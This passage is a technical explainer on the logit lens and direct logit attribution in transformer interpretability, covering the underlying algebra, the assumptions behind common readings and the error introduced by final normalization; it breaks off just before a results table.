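# The logit lens and direct logit attribution: what holds by algebra and what is assumed

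## What the two methods compute

The logit lens and direct logit attribution (DLA) are methods from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of trained neural networks. Every language model contains a matrix that turns its final internal state into a score for each possible next word. The logit lens applies this matrix to a state from partway through the model, and DLA applies it to the output of a single component. Both return words with scores, which are easy to read but harder to interpret correctly.

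### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At every position in the text, not only the last, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as a prediction of what comes next. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *PatchLens* that having predictions at every position confused the philosophy graduate students who tried the logit lens in their workshop.

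The model starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries and is processed by 48 layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention heads, which work in parallel, bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and they are the only components that move information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then applies a nonlinear transformation at each position separately.

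What matters most for the two methods is that none of these components overwrites the vector. Each one computes an output and adds it to what is already there. The running total at a given position is the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it equals

$$h_\ell = e + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k),$$

where $e$ is the embedding (the vector from the initial lookup), $a_k$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of the MLP layer. The attention term splits further. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that the usual description, in which a layer stacks the results of its heads and multiplies them by one matrix, is equivalent to each head adding its own vector independently.

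Before the model converts the last residual-stream vector into scores, it rescales it. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm for this final normalization:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the entries of $h$, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are vectors fixed in training, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean and has no $\beta$:

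$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}},$$

with $d$ the number of entries. (In practice both divisors include a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) The division is the only nonlinear step in either formula. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, suggests a simple check, which is to ask what happens when the input doubles. A linear operation would double its output, while the normalized vector stays practically the same.

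The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then produces the scores. The score of a token is the dot product of its row with the normalized vector, and its name is the logit. Finally the softmax turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a token that leads another by 2 logits is about seven times as probable. Nanda recommends this logit difference as a measure because it isolates one choice. If a sentence calls for a name and the candidates are "Mary" and "John", the difference between their logits leaves out whatever the model does to establish that a name should come next.

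### The two formulas

The logit lens runs the last two steps early. For the residual stream after layer $\ell$ it computes

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell),$$

where Norm is the model's own final normalization. A softmax turns the result into probabilities, and the ranked tokens or probabilities form the readout for that layer and position. At the last layer the formula is simply the model's output step, so there the readout and the true output coincide. Researchers use the lens to follow a prediction through the depth of a model and to see at which layer a given token comes to the top.

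Definitions differ slightly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) omit the normalization from the formula in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. *MicroLens* and *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, both from November 2026, include it, as is usual today.

DLA takes one term of the sum in place of the running total. For a component with output $c$, which may be a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron, its direct contribution to the logit of token $t$ is

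$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{W_U[t]\cdot(\gamma \odot c)}{\rho}.$$

$W_U[t]$ is the unembedding row for token $t$, and $\rho$ is the number that the final normalization divided by in the actual run. (With LayerNorm, one first subtracts from $c$ the mean of its entries.) Using a frozen scale means treating $\rho$ as a constant. To attribute a logit difference, one replaces $W_U[t]$ with the difference between the two tokens' rows. A positive value then means that the component directly adds more to the first token's logit than to the second's, and a negative value means the reverse.

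Researchers use DLA to find out which components write an answer into the residual stream. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a study of how models learn from examples in the prompt, applies it to the margin between two possible labels. In one breakdown, attention contributes +0.66 in layers 30 to 35 and +0.14 in layers 21 to 29, while the late MLP layers contribute −0.11, slightly reducing the margin. The contribution is therefore concentrated in a few late layers. The paper also breaks the direct effect down by attention head. In one Qwen model, 14 heads account for half of it and 46 account for 80%.

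The two methods scale activations differently. As Nanda explains, the lens normally recomputes the final normalization for each intermediate state, whereas DLA uses the divisor from the end of the forward pass throughout. The amount a token's logit rises between layers under the lens therefore need not equal the DLA of the components in between.

### How to read a readout

The logit lens comes from a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*, by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist. The post plots readouts from the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, in a grid where each column is a position in the text and each row is a layer. Each cell contains the top token for that layer and position, and its colour shows that token's logit. Outlined cells match the model's final top token.

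In the abstract, the word after "model with 175..." is "billion". At an intermediate layer, the top token is "million". In later layers it is a comma, which is also the model's final prediction. The intermediate readout ("million"), the model's prediction (the comma) and the correct continuation ("billion") are therefore three different tokens.

The cell means that the residual-stream vector at that position, once normalized, had a larger dot product with the row for "million" than with any of the other 50,256 rows. It does not show how close the runner-up was, and GPT-2 never output "million" here. Saying that the model first thought of "million" and then changed its mind goes further than the cell does. The post describes the lens as showing what GPT "believes" after each step, with the quotation marks in the original, but cautions that the lens captures only some of what is going on.

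Nostalgebraist reported that the guesses across the passage were generally nonsense in some very early layers, then words of the right grammatical kind, and then good guesses well before the last layer. One of the exceptions was in a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma". The model correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top guess only in the very last layers.

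The top token gives little information about a distribution over 50,257 tokens, so the post also compares whole distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, divide each token's probability in the first distribution by its probability in the second, take the logarithm, and average the results using the first distribution as weights. The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Swapping them can change the value, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense.

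That last property led to a correction to the post. The first plots compared each layer's readout with the final output, and GPT-2 seemed to discard its input in a single jump after the first layer and then move smoothly toward its prediction. A commenter, Gurkenglas, objected that KL values do not measure distances along a path. When nostalgebraist compared the same readouts with the input as well, the jump remained but was far smaller, and some input tokens kept fairly high ranks for many layers.

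### Probes and interventions

Three other techniques often appear alongside the two methods.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that a probe needs labels and separate training for each layer, while the logit lens uses only what the model already contains.

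In an ablation, the researcher replaces a component's output during a run with zero, an average, or its value on another input, then measures how the model's output changes. Zero is the simplest choice but is arbitrary, because later components may depend on the usual size of their inputs.

Activation patching copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another, to test whether the vector carries the information that distinguishes the prompts. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer 20 vector at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changes the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

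The logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for that same vector at "Tower". Someone who looked only at the top token would have missed "Paris", the word that the vector went on to produce. Ablation and patching change the run and measure the effect, while the logit lens, DLA and probes leave the run unchanged.

### From the additive view to routine use

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic credited the 2020 post but argued that, because the residual stream is only a sum, it is more natural to multiply out the weights and study how each part of the sum connects to the logits than to study the stream itself. DLA is based on this reasoning. They developed it on transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and they set normalization aside, so their paper left open how well the decomposition would describe large models.

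In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In their task, the model reads a sentence about Mary and John going to a store, which stops after "John gave a drink to", and has to supply the missing name, "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases. The average logit difference is 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

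Wang and colleagues found the heads responsible with path patching, not by projecting onto the unembedding, as later accounts sometimes imply. Path patching is a form of activation patching that alters only what a head sends along chosen routes, in this case directly to the logits. Three heads in the late layers stood out as raising the logit difference. Wang and colleagues then used the projection to test what these heads do. The more a head attended to a name, the further its output pointed along that name's row of the unembedding, with a correlation above 0.81. In a second test, they fed names through the heads' weights, and the same name came out among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The case for these "name mover heads" is strong because both an intervention and a readout support it.

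Both methods are still in everyday use. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, call them standard tools and apply them to five open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They study long calculations that a model gets right except for one wrong plus or minus sign. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B gives 323 for a determinant whose value is 83 because of a single sign error.

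They used the logit lens to track, layer by layer, how far the sign the model wrote led the other sign. In the determinant task, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the network for 72% to 97% of the errors, depending on the model. They then used DLA to find which MLP layers produced the lead. In Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, DLA attributed the lead mainly to layers 77 and 79, and layer 79 pushed toward whichever sign the model was about to write. In Qwen, layer 75 pushed toward minus even when the model then wrote a plus.

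The same study shows that a readout can mislead when taken at face value. In some Qwen cases, the lead peaked at the very start because the embedding of the preceding token already leaned toward minus before any layer had run. That lean disappeared in the middle of the network, and the sign settled only at 95% to 99% of the depth. The peak alone would suggest an early decision. Agarwal and colleagues caught the problem because they also checked from which layer onward the lead stayed positive.

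The logit lens returns tokens even when it does not apply, so trusting them requires some other justification. In GPT-2, any vector of the right length, even a random one, yields 50,257 logits, one of which will be the largest. Training forces only the network's final hidden state to fit the unembedding, and on some models the early readouts are of little use. Yet *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the readout as "the current belief of the model", though a noisy one in early layers. Barez and colleagues make the weaker claim that the tokens show at most what can be recovered from a state, which may differ from what the model uses.

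## What the algebra guarantees and what it leaves open

Some of what the logit lens and direct logit attribution return needs no experimental support, because it follows from the formulas the model uses to compute its output. The usual descriptions of the results go beyond what those formulas guarantee.

### The logits as a sum of contributions

After the last layer $L$, the residual-stream vector is the embedding plus the output of every component. Call these vectors $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$, with $c_0$ the embedding, so that $h_L = \sum_i c_i$. In a model with RMSNorm, the logit of token $t$ is then

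$$z_t = \frac{W_U[t]\cdot(\gamma\odot h_L)}{\rho} = \sum_i \frac{W_U[t]\cdot(\gamma\odot c_i)}{\rho} = \sum_i \mathrm{DLA}_t(c_i).$$

The middle step holds because multiplying by $\gamma$ and taking a dot product are both linear, so applying them to a sum gives the same result as applying them to each part and adding the results. The divisor $\rho$ does not split this way because it depends on the whole of $h_L$, but in a finished run it is a single known number that divides every term. Freezing the scale therefore introduces no error into a description of that run. Errors arise only when someone uses the terms to predict a run in which a component has changed, because $\rho$ would change too.

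With LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is also linear, so the logit still splits into a sum of contributions from the components. The only extra term is $W_U[t]\cdot\beta$, from the vector $\beta$, which is the same on every prompt and belongs to no component. Bias vectors inside the layers can be treated as separate terms or included with the component that adds them.

The derivation depends on where the model normalizes. In the pre-norm design, which GPT-2 and nearly all later language models use, each layer takes a normalized copy of the stream as input and leaves the stream itself unchanged. In the older post-norm design, the model normalizes the stream itself after every addition, so the final state is no longer a plain sum of the components' outputs. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which studies a post-norm chess-playing network, therefore extends the logit lens to account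 for the extra normalizations.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied the decomposition to 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small, trained from scratch on web text. The last few MLP layers contributed almost all of the final answer's logit, and the last one contributed about a third of it. Attention and the embedding contributed almost nothing directly.

"About a third" is informative there because the main terms have the same sign, which exactness alone does not ensure. Oskin also trained models with a penalty that pushed every layer's readout toward the final answer. These models predicted text about as well as the ordinary ones, but their MLP layers contributed +9,103 to the answer's logit while attention contributed −8,113. In the ordinary models, the MLP total was +255. The decomposition is exact in both cases, but a component's share of the total means little when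 the terms nearly cancel.

### Why only differences count

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. This matters more for direct logit attribution (DLA) than for the output as a whole, because a single component can produce such a shift. If a component adds 5 to every logit, its DLA is +5 for every token, but its direct effect on the prediction is zero.

There are two ways to remove the shift. One is the logit difference between two chosen tokens. The other, for cases without an obvious rival token, is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

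$$\tilde z_t = z_t - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{s} z_s.$$

Subtracting the mean logit from every logit has the same effect as subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from each row. If every DLA term uses these centred rows, the terms add up exactly to the centred logits. Oskin centres the logits in the penalty that compares each layer's readout with the final output. Without centring, a large constant shared by all the logits can make two sets of logits look alike even when they predict different words.

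Centred logits are measured relative to an average that gives every token equal weight. A component can therefore raise the centred logits of all the plausible tokens by lowering the logits of forty thousand implausible ones, without affecting which plausible token the model favours. To explain why a model chose one token over another, it is better to use the difference between their logits.

### The logit lens as a shortened sum

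The logit lens follows from the same formula. Split the final state into what is there after layer $\ell$ and what the later layers add:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L}(a_k+m_k)\Big).$$

If every layer after $\ell$ added nothing, the sum on the right would be zero and the model would output exactly $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$, which is the logit lens. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the lens this way. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it the same way and uses the term "pseudo-logits".

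The formula also fixes how the lens relates to DLA. In a model with RMSNorm, let $\rho_\ell$ be the divisor the lens computes from $h_\ell$, and $\rho$ the one from the end of the run. Then

$$\mathrm{lens}_\ell[t] = \frac{\rho}{\rho_\ell}\sum_{c_i \text{ written up to layer } \ell}\mathrm{DLA}_t(c_i).$$

The factor in front is positive and the same for every token. Adding up the DLA terms through layer $\ell$ therefore gives the same ranking of tokens as the lens at layer $\ell$, and the two can differ only in how far apart the tokens are. (With LayerNorm the ranking can differ slightly, because the contribution from $\beta$ does not scale with the rest.)

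Chen, Xu and colleagues put the shortened sum into a more general framework. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (2026), presented at the ICLR machine learning conference, builds on Taylor series, which approximate a function near a chosen base point from its value and derivatives there. A jet of order $k$ keeps the terms up to the $k$-th derivative. Write $\mathrm{Dec}$ for the model's output step, that is, the final normalization followed by the unembedding. The order-zero jet of $\mathrm{Dec}$ at base point $h_\ell$ consists only of the value $\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)$, which is the logit lens. Hence

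$$\mathrm{Dec}(h_L) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Dec}(h_\ell)}_{\text{logit lens}} + \underbrace{\delta_\ell}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The equation always holds because $\delta_\ell$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Chen and colleagues present their expansions as ways of rewriting a computation, not as approximations, and note that the remainder need not shrink as the order rises, so its size has to be measured. For sentences run through two GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo-2.7B, the expanded logits had average cosine similarities of roughly 0.85 to 1 with the true logits.

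Higher-order expansions give new lenses. The first-order lens adds the derivative of $\mathrm{Dec}$ at $h_\ell$, multiplied by $h_L - h_\ell$. Chen and colleagues found that it tracks the model's output more closely than the logit lens and gives more sensible tokens on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens works badly. They suggest that it may capture indirect effects of early layers.

Close agreement between the order-one readout and the model's output is weak evidence that the prediction was present at layer $\ell$. The readout uses the difference $h_L - h_\ell$, which contains everything the later layers wrote and therefore much of the answer. With a frozen scale, $\mathrm{Dec}$ is linear apart from a constant, so the order-one expansion returns the model's exact logits from any base point, including a random vector.

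### An example with two coordinates

In a toy model, the residual stream has two coordinates and the vocabulary has two tokens. The logit of token A is coordinate 1, the logit of token B is coordinate 2, and the normalization divides by 1. The embedding is (0, 0.5). An attention head H writes (3, 0), and a later MLP writes (−2.5, 1).

| Component | Vector written | Contribution to A minus B | Lens reading of A minus B afterwards |
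|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Head H | (3, 0) | +3 | +2.5 |
| MLP | (−2.5, 1) | −3.5 | −1 |

The final state is (0.5, 1.5), so the model predicts B at odds of about 2.7 to 1. The three contributions sum to −1, as they must. After H, the lens gives +2.5, which favors A at odds of about 12 to 1. The remainder at that point is (−2.5, 1), the vector that the MLP adds next.

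All the numbers in the table are correct, but they don't establish that H made A the model's provisional answer and that the MLP then replaced it. Several other accounts fit the numbers equally well.

### Four assumptions behind the usual reading

Coordinate 1 may not represent A at the depth where H writes. The MLP could use a large value there as a signal for something else, such as the sentence being a question, and the coordinate would be connected to A only at the unembedding. Reading +2.5 as "A" relies on the shared-basis assumption that a direction means the same thing at an earlier layer as at the output.

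Suppose instead that the MLP writes (−2.5, 1) on every prompt, whatever H does. Then A wins only if the lens reading after H is more than +3.5, and a reading of +2.5 reliably indicates B. Belrose and colleagues raise this problem for the logit lens in general. Setting the later updates to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since their average may be far from zero and the network may depend on that average as a constant correction. Their first repair adds a learned constant vector for each layer to the state before decoding. Using the lens without such a repair assumes that the later updates have no systematic offset.

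The MLP may also have read H's output and written most of its negative, which is called erasure. H's term in the sum is still +3, although the MLP has cancelled 2.5 of it in the same coordinate. Treating +3 as H's share of the final answer assumes persistence, meaning that what a component writes stays in the stream until the output. One run cannot distinguish erasure from a constant offset, because the vectors are identical in both cases and the sum does not show what the MLP would have written without H.

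Finally, a lens returns tokens for every state, even though a state may not encode a prediction of the next token at all. Attention heads at later positions can read the state, so it may carry information that matters only several words later.

Oskin's models show why the last assumption matters. Attention contributed almost nothing to the answer's logit, yet a transformer without attention could not use any earlier word. Oskin argues that attention averages vectors from many positions, so if those vectors already held predictions, averaging would mix up the predictions of different positions. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees toward the model's output direction. The loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05.

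The result does not cover every attention head. The name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model of the same size, write the answer directly. Oskin also describes the intermediate content as lying in directions that the unembedding discards, which is too strong if taken literally. The residual stream has 768 entries and the unembedding has 50,257 rows, so hardly any direction is orthogonal to every row. Oskin measures the angle between the logits of a component's output and the model's final logits. An output at 90 degrees still raises the logits of some tokens, and a lens will show those tokens.

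Which assumptions a reader needs depends on the claim:

| Method | Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | If the later layers added nothing, the model would output this distribution | Nothing further |
| Logit lens | The state at this layer already represents A, or does not yet do so | Shared basis, no later offset, next-token content |
| Logit lens | At this layer the model is on its way to answering A | All four |
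| DLA | In this run, the component's term in A minus B is +3 | Nothing further, given the frozen scale |
| DLA | The final lead of A over B owes +3 to this component | Persistence |
| DLA | The component's role in the model is to promote A | Shared basis, persistence, next-token content |
| DLA | A component whose term is near zero is unimportant | Next-token content |

DLA's basic claims require fewer assumptions than the lens does. The skip connection carries a component's output unchanged to the end of the model, where the unembedding is the right matrix to read it with, so the direct term does not depend on how the layers in between use the same direction. Later offsets don't change the direct term either, because they appear in the sum as separate terms. A constant output can still mislead, however. If H wrote (3, 0) on every prompt, its +3 would be correct for each run but would not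 explain why the model answers differently on different prompts.

Some researchers limit themselves to claims that don't require a shared basis across layers. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens to a trained alternative because it is measuring how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, rather than what the state will become after further processing. By this measure, a state that holds the answer in some other form counts as far away.

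### Why the architecture does not imply a shared basis

The logit lens depends more on the shared-basis assumption than on any other, and rotations show that the structure of a transformer does not guarantee it.

Start with a rotation of everything. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. Multiply the embedding and every matrix that writes into the stream by $Q$, and give every matrix that reads from the stream, including the unembedding, the inverse $Q^\top$. Each state $h_\ell$ becomes $Qh_\ell$. RMSNorm without its gains $\gamma$ only divides a vector by a number that depends on its length, so $\mathrm{Norm}(Qh)=Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h)$, and the lens gives

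$$(W_U Q^\top)\,\mathrm{Norm}(Qh_\ell) = W_U Q^\top Q\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

Applying the same rotation to the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix changes neither the readouts nor the output. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, states the invariance of the output as a theorem, and *ARO* (2026) stresses that it is exact only when all these parts share the same rotation.

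The normalization needs some preparation first. The gains multiply each entry separately, and a rotation mixes the entries, so the two operations cannot simply trade places. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore absorbs the gains into the neighbouring weight matrices before rotating. For the final normalization this means multiplying each column of $W_U$ by the matching entry of $\gamma$. LayerNorm has a further complication, which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out: subtracting the mean singles out one direction, the vector whose entries are all equal. The remedy is to do the subtraction with a matrix,

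$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones. As *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows, LayerNorm is then RMSNorm applied to the centred vector, followed by gains and an offset, and neighbouring linear layers can absorb the centring and the gains.

So the choice of axes for the model as a whole is arbitrary, and training seems to make it at random. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, each trained from a different random start. The copies' residual streams differed by rotations that were statistically indistinguishable from random. This doesn't harm the logit lens, because each copy's unembedding matches its own residual stream.

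Rotating only one layer's state, however, can change the lens's output. The state after H is (3, 0.5), for which the lens gives +2.5 and predicts A. If the network instead stored that state after a quarter turn, as (−0.5, 3), the state would contain the same information, but the lens would give −3.5 and predict B because the unembedding had not turned with it. For the network's output to stay the same, a later layer would have to write (3.5, −2.5) to undo the turn.

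The rotation affects DLA too. In the rotated version the embedding is (−0.5, 0) and H writes (0, 3). The MLP can add the correction, (3.5, −2.5), to its original output, (−2.5, 1), and write (1, −1.5). The final state is (0.5, 1.5), as before, but the contributions to A minus B are now −0.5, −3 and +2.5. H appears to favour B and the MLP to favour A, the reverse of the original table, though the two networks give the same answer. Both sets of contributions are exact, but they cannot support a statement about H's role.

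In a real transformer, the skip connection always carries the unrotated state forward, so some layer has to add the difference between the rotated and unrotated states to make such a turn. For a quarter turn, that difference is about 1.4 times as long as the state. Each layer also reads a normalized copy of the stream, which doesn't include the state's length, so it could not produce a correction of the right size for every input.

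A network can violate the assumption without rotating whole states. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation. Some trained models violate the assumption badly. Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, all of which are ordinary transformers with skip connections.

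### Why training may favour one anyway

*interpreting GPT* raised the rotation problem in 2020 and gave two reasons why GPT-2 might avoid it. One is that GPT-2 has skip connections: each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so it doesn't have to learn to pass the state on unchanged, and the basis stays the same unless there is a reason to change it.

The other reason is weight decay, a training term that penalizes large weights in proportion to their squares. If one layer makes a total change of size $v$, the penalty is proportional to $v^2$. If $n$ layers share the change equally, the penalty is proportional to $n(v/n)^2 = v^2/n$. Training should therefore favor many small changes in the same direction over one large change. This argument assumes that the size of a layer's output is proportional to the size of its weights, which is only roughly right. It also fits poorly with the jump that nostalgebraist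 saw after GPT-2's first layer, since gradual change should leave the early layers looking like the input.

*Residual Alignment* (2024) provides good evidence for the effect of skip connections. It measured which directions in each layer's input that layer's output is most sensitive to in image classifiers. These directions line up across depth in trained networks with skip connections, but not before training or in networks without skip connections.

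Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, studied 16-layer networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. They compared the leading input direction of each layer's weight matrix with that of the next layer, using the absolute cosine, which is 1 for identical directions. The average was 0.96 with skip connections and a standard activation function (the nonlinear step inside a layer), and between 0.04 and 0.36 without skip connections.

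Skip connections were not enough by themselves. When Jeong and colleagues kept them but removed the activation function, the figure was only 0.26. The reason is a piece of algebra that bears directly on the rotation argument. Without the activation, a layer multiplies its input by $T_\ell = I + W_\ell$, where $I$ is the skip connection. For any invertible matrices $M_\ell$ at the interfaces between layers, the replacement

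$$T_\ell \;\to\; M_\ell\, T_\ell\, M_{\ell-1}^{-1}$$

leaves the whole network's function unchanged, because neighbouring factors cancel. Every layer can therefore have its own basis at no cost, skip connections or not. An activation function that acts on each entry separately removes this freedom, because it does not commute with a rotation. Only a change of basis common to all layers remains free.

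Two further experiments support this account. In the first, rotating individual layers after training destroyed the alignment in both networks. The rotation broke the network with activation functions but did not harm the one without them. In the second, which started from very small weights, the alignment of the network without activation functions was 0.99 after one pass through the data and about 0.19 after fifteen. Its accuracy dipped as the alignment fell and then recovered to 92%, but the alignment did not recover. A network can therefore perform well even when its layers use unrelated bases.

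This supports the logit lens less strongly than one might conclude from the figure of 0.96, which covers only the strongest direction in each layer. The average alignment over all directions, weighted by their strength, was about 0.25. The 0.96 is also a comparison of neighbouring layers, whereas the lens needs an early layer to agree with the output, perhaps forty layers away. Pretrained language models also differ in how closely their neighbouring layers align. In Llama-3.1-8B, the leading directions in which neighbouring layers write into the stream have an average cosine of 0.89 for attention and 0.70 for the MLPs, whereas Gemma-3-12B shows little such structure.

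Skip connections also don't determine which basis the layers share. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considered whether they might align a network with its input embedding, and concluded that they would just as readily align it with whatever basis the random early layers produce. GPT-2 partly avoids this problem because, unlike models with separate matrices, it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which ties both ends of the residual stream to the same token vectors.

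The evidence that weight decay produces a shared basis is weaker. Jeong and colleagues list no weight decay in their training setup and still obtained strong alignment, so it does not appear to be necessary. Oskin used weight decay at the common value of 0.1 in models with skip connections, but the directions that represent concepts still turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. If they kept turning in the same plane, they would turn nearly 90 degrees over three layers. The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of weight decay, but together they suggest that it neither creates a shared basis nor guarantees one.

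The concept directions turn between layers, but most of their arrangement stays the same. Assuming no movement accounts for 76% of the arrangement at the next layer, and the best rotation raises this to 93%. The directions stay at about 90 degrees to the model's answer as they turn, so the turning does not carry content toward the output.

Oskin then tested the thought experiment from *interpreting GPT* by training models with a fixed random rotation inserted halfway through the network. A training penalty kept the first half's readouts away from the answer and pointed the second half's toward it. Seven of eight such models trained successfully, compared with five of nine ordinary models. Their perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 19.3, against 19.2 for the ordinary models. A transformer can therefore predict about equally well with a rotation in the middle when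 the rotation is built in. Training apparently did not produce one on its own in these models, as Oskin looked for content that reached the output by rotation and found none.

Oskin found that the last few layers mostly add new content to the state rather than rotate it. The best-fitting rotation explained only 38% of the change in the state, and 64% of the resulting state was new content. This distinction matters when a lens returns nonsense at an early layer, because the answer may be there in another basis, in which case a suitable change of basis should reveal it, or later layers may not have written it yet.

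## Measuring the error from the final normalization

Direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps the divisor from the actual run. Removing a component changes the divisor, which rescales every other component's contribution, and DLA omits this rescaling. DLA equals a component's direct effect (the change in the output when later components keep their original values) only if the divisor keeps its original value too.

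### Frozen and recomputed scale

The gap is large in the two-coordinate example when RMSNorm, with gains of 1, replaces the division by 1. The final state is (0.5, 1.5), so the divisor is $\sqrt{(0.25+2.25)/2} = 1.118$. Head H wrote (3, 0), so its DLA for A minus B is 3/1.118 = 2.68. Removing H while holding the MLP's output fixed changes the final state to (−2.5, 1.5) and raises the divisor to 2.062, so A minus B falls from −0.89 to −1.94. With a recomputed scale, the direct effect of H is therefore 1.05, less than half its DLA.

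| Component | DLA (frozen scale) | Direct effect (recomputed scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.45 | −0.26 |
| Head H | +2.68 | +1.05 |
| MLP | −3.13 | −2.06 |
| Sum | −0.89 | −1.27 |

The frozen-scale column adds up to the model's actual logit difference. The other column does not, because each row uses a different divisor.

In general, let $z$ be the logit or logit difference, $\rho$ the original divisor and $\rho'$ the divisor without component $c$. Then

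$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{\rho}{\rho'}\,\mathrm{DLA}(c) + \Big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho'}\Big)z.$$

(With LayerNorm, $z$ excludes the constant that comes from $\beta$.) Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive an equivalent formula for replacing a head's output. The last term is important because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share, so a small change in the divisor can change the direct effect substantially. Suppose the logit is 10, a head's DLA is 0.5, and $\rho/\rho'$ is 1.02. The direct effect is then 0.31. If the ratio is 1.06, the direct effect is −0.07, so removing the head raises the logit even though its DLA is positive.

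Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's DLA was positive. Attention and the MLP in each layer of this model run in parallel, so only the final normalization can change in response to a change in a last-layer head.

For another head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its DLA was highest. The divisor fell on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 100% when they used zero. They suggest that components often point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing one makes the stream shorter. (In the toy example, H and the MLP oppose each other, and the divisor rises.) They chose both heads because they show the effect clearly, so these percentages are not typical.

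### Removing normalization from GPT-2

One way to study the error is to build a model without it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) did this for GPT-2 small by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm, its only nonlinear part, with a constant. Heimersheim replaced the standard deviations gradually, with training in between, because replacing them all at once broke the model beyond repair. After about 500 million tokens of training, the best version had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same training but kept its normalization.

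Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2 (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). They first removed the normalizations before the MLPs, one layer at a time. Next they removed those that feed the queries and keys in attention, which determine which positions a head attends to, and then those that feed the values, which determine what it copies from them. They removed the final normalization last. Removing a normalization usually made the loss jump, and a few training steps brought it back down. They also added a penalty that pushed the standard deviations at different positions toward a common value, because an earlier version without it had failed on the larger models.

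The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. On held-out web text, the results were:

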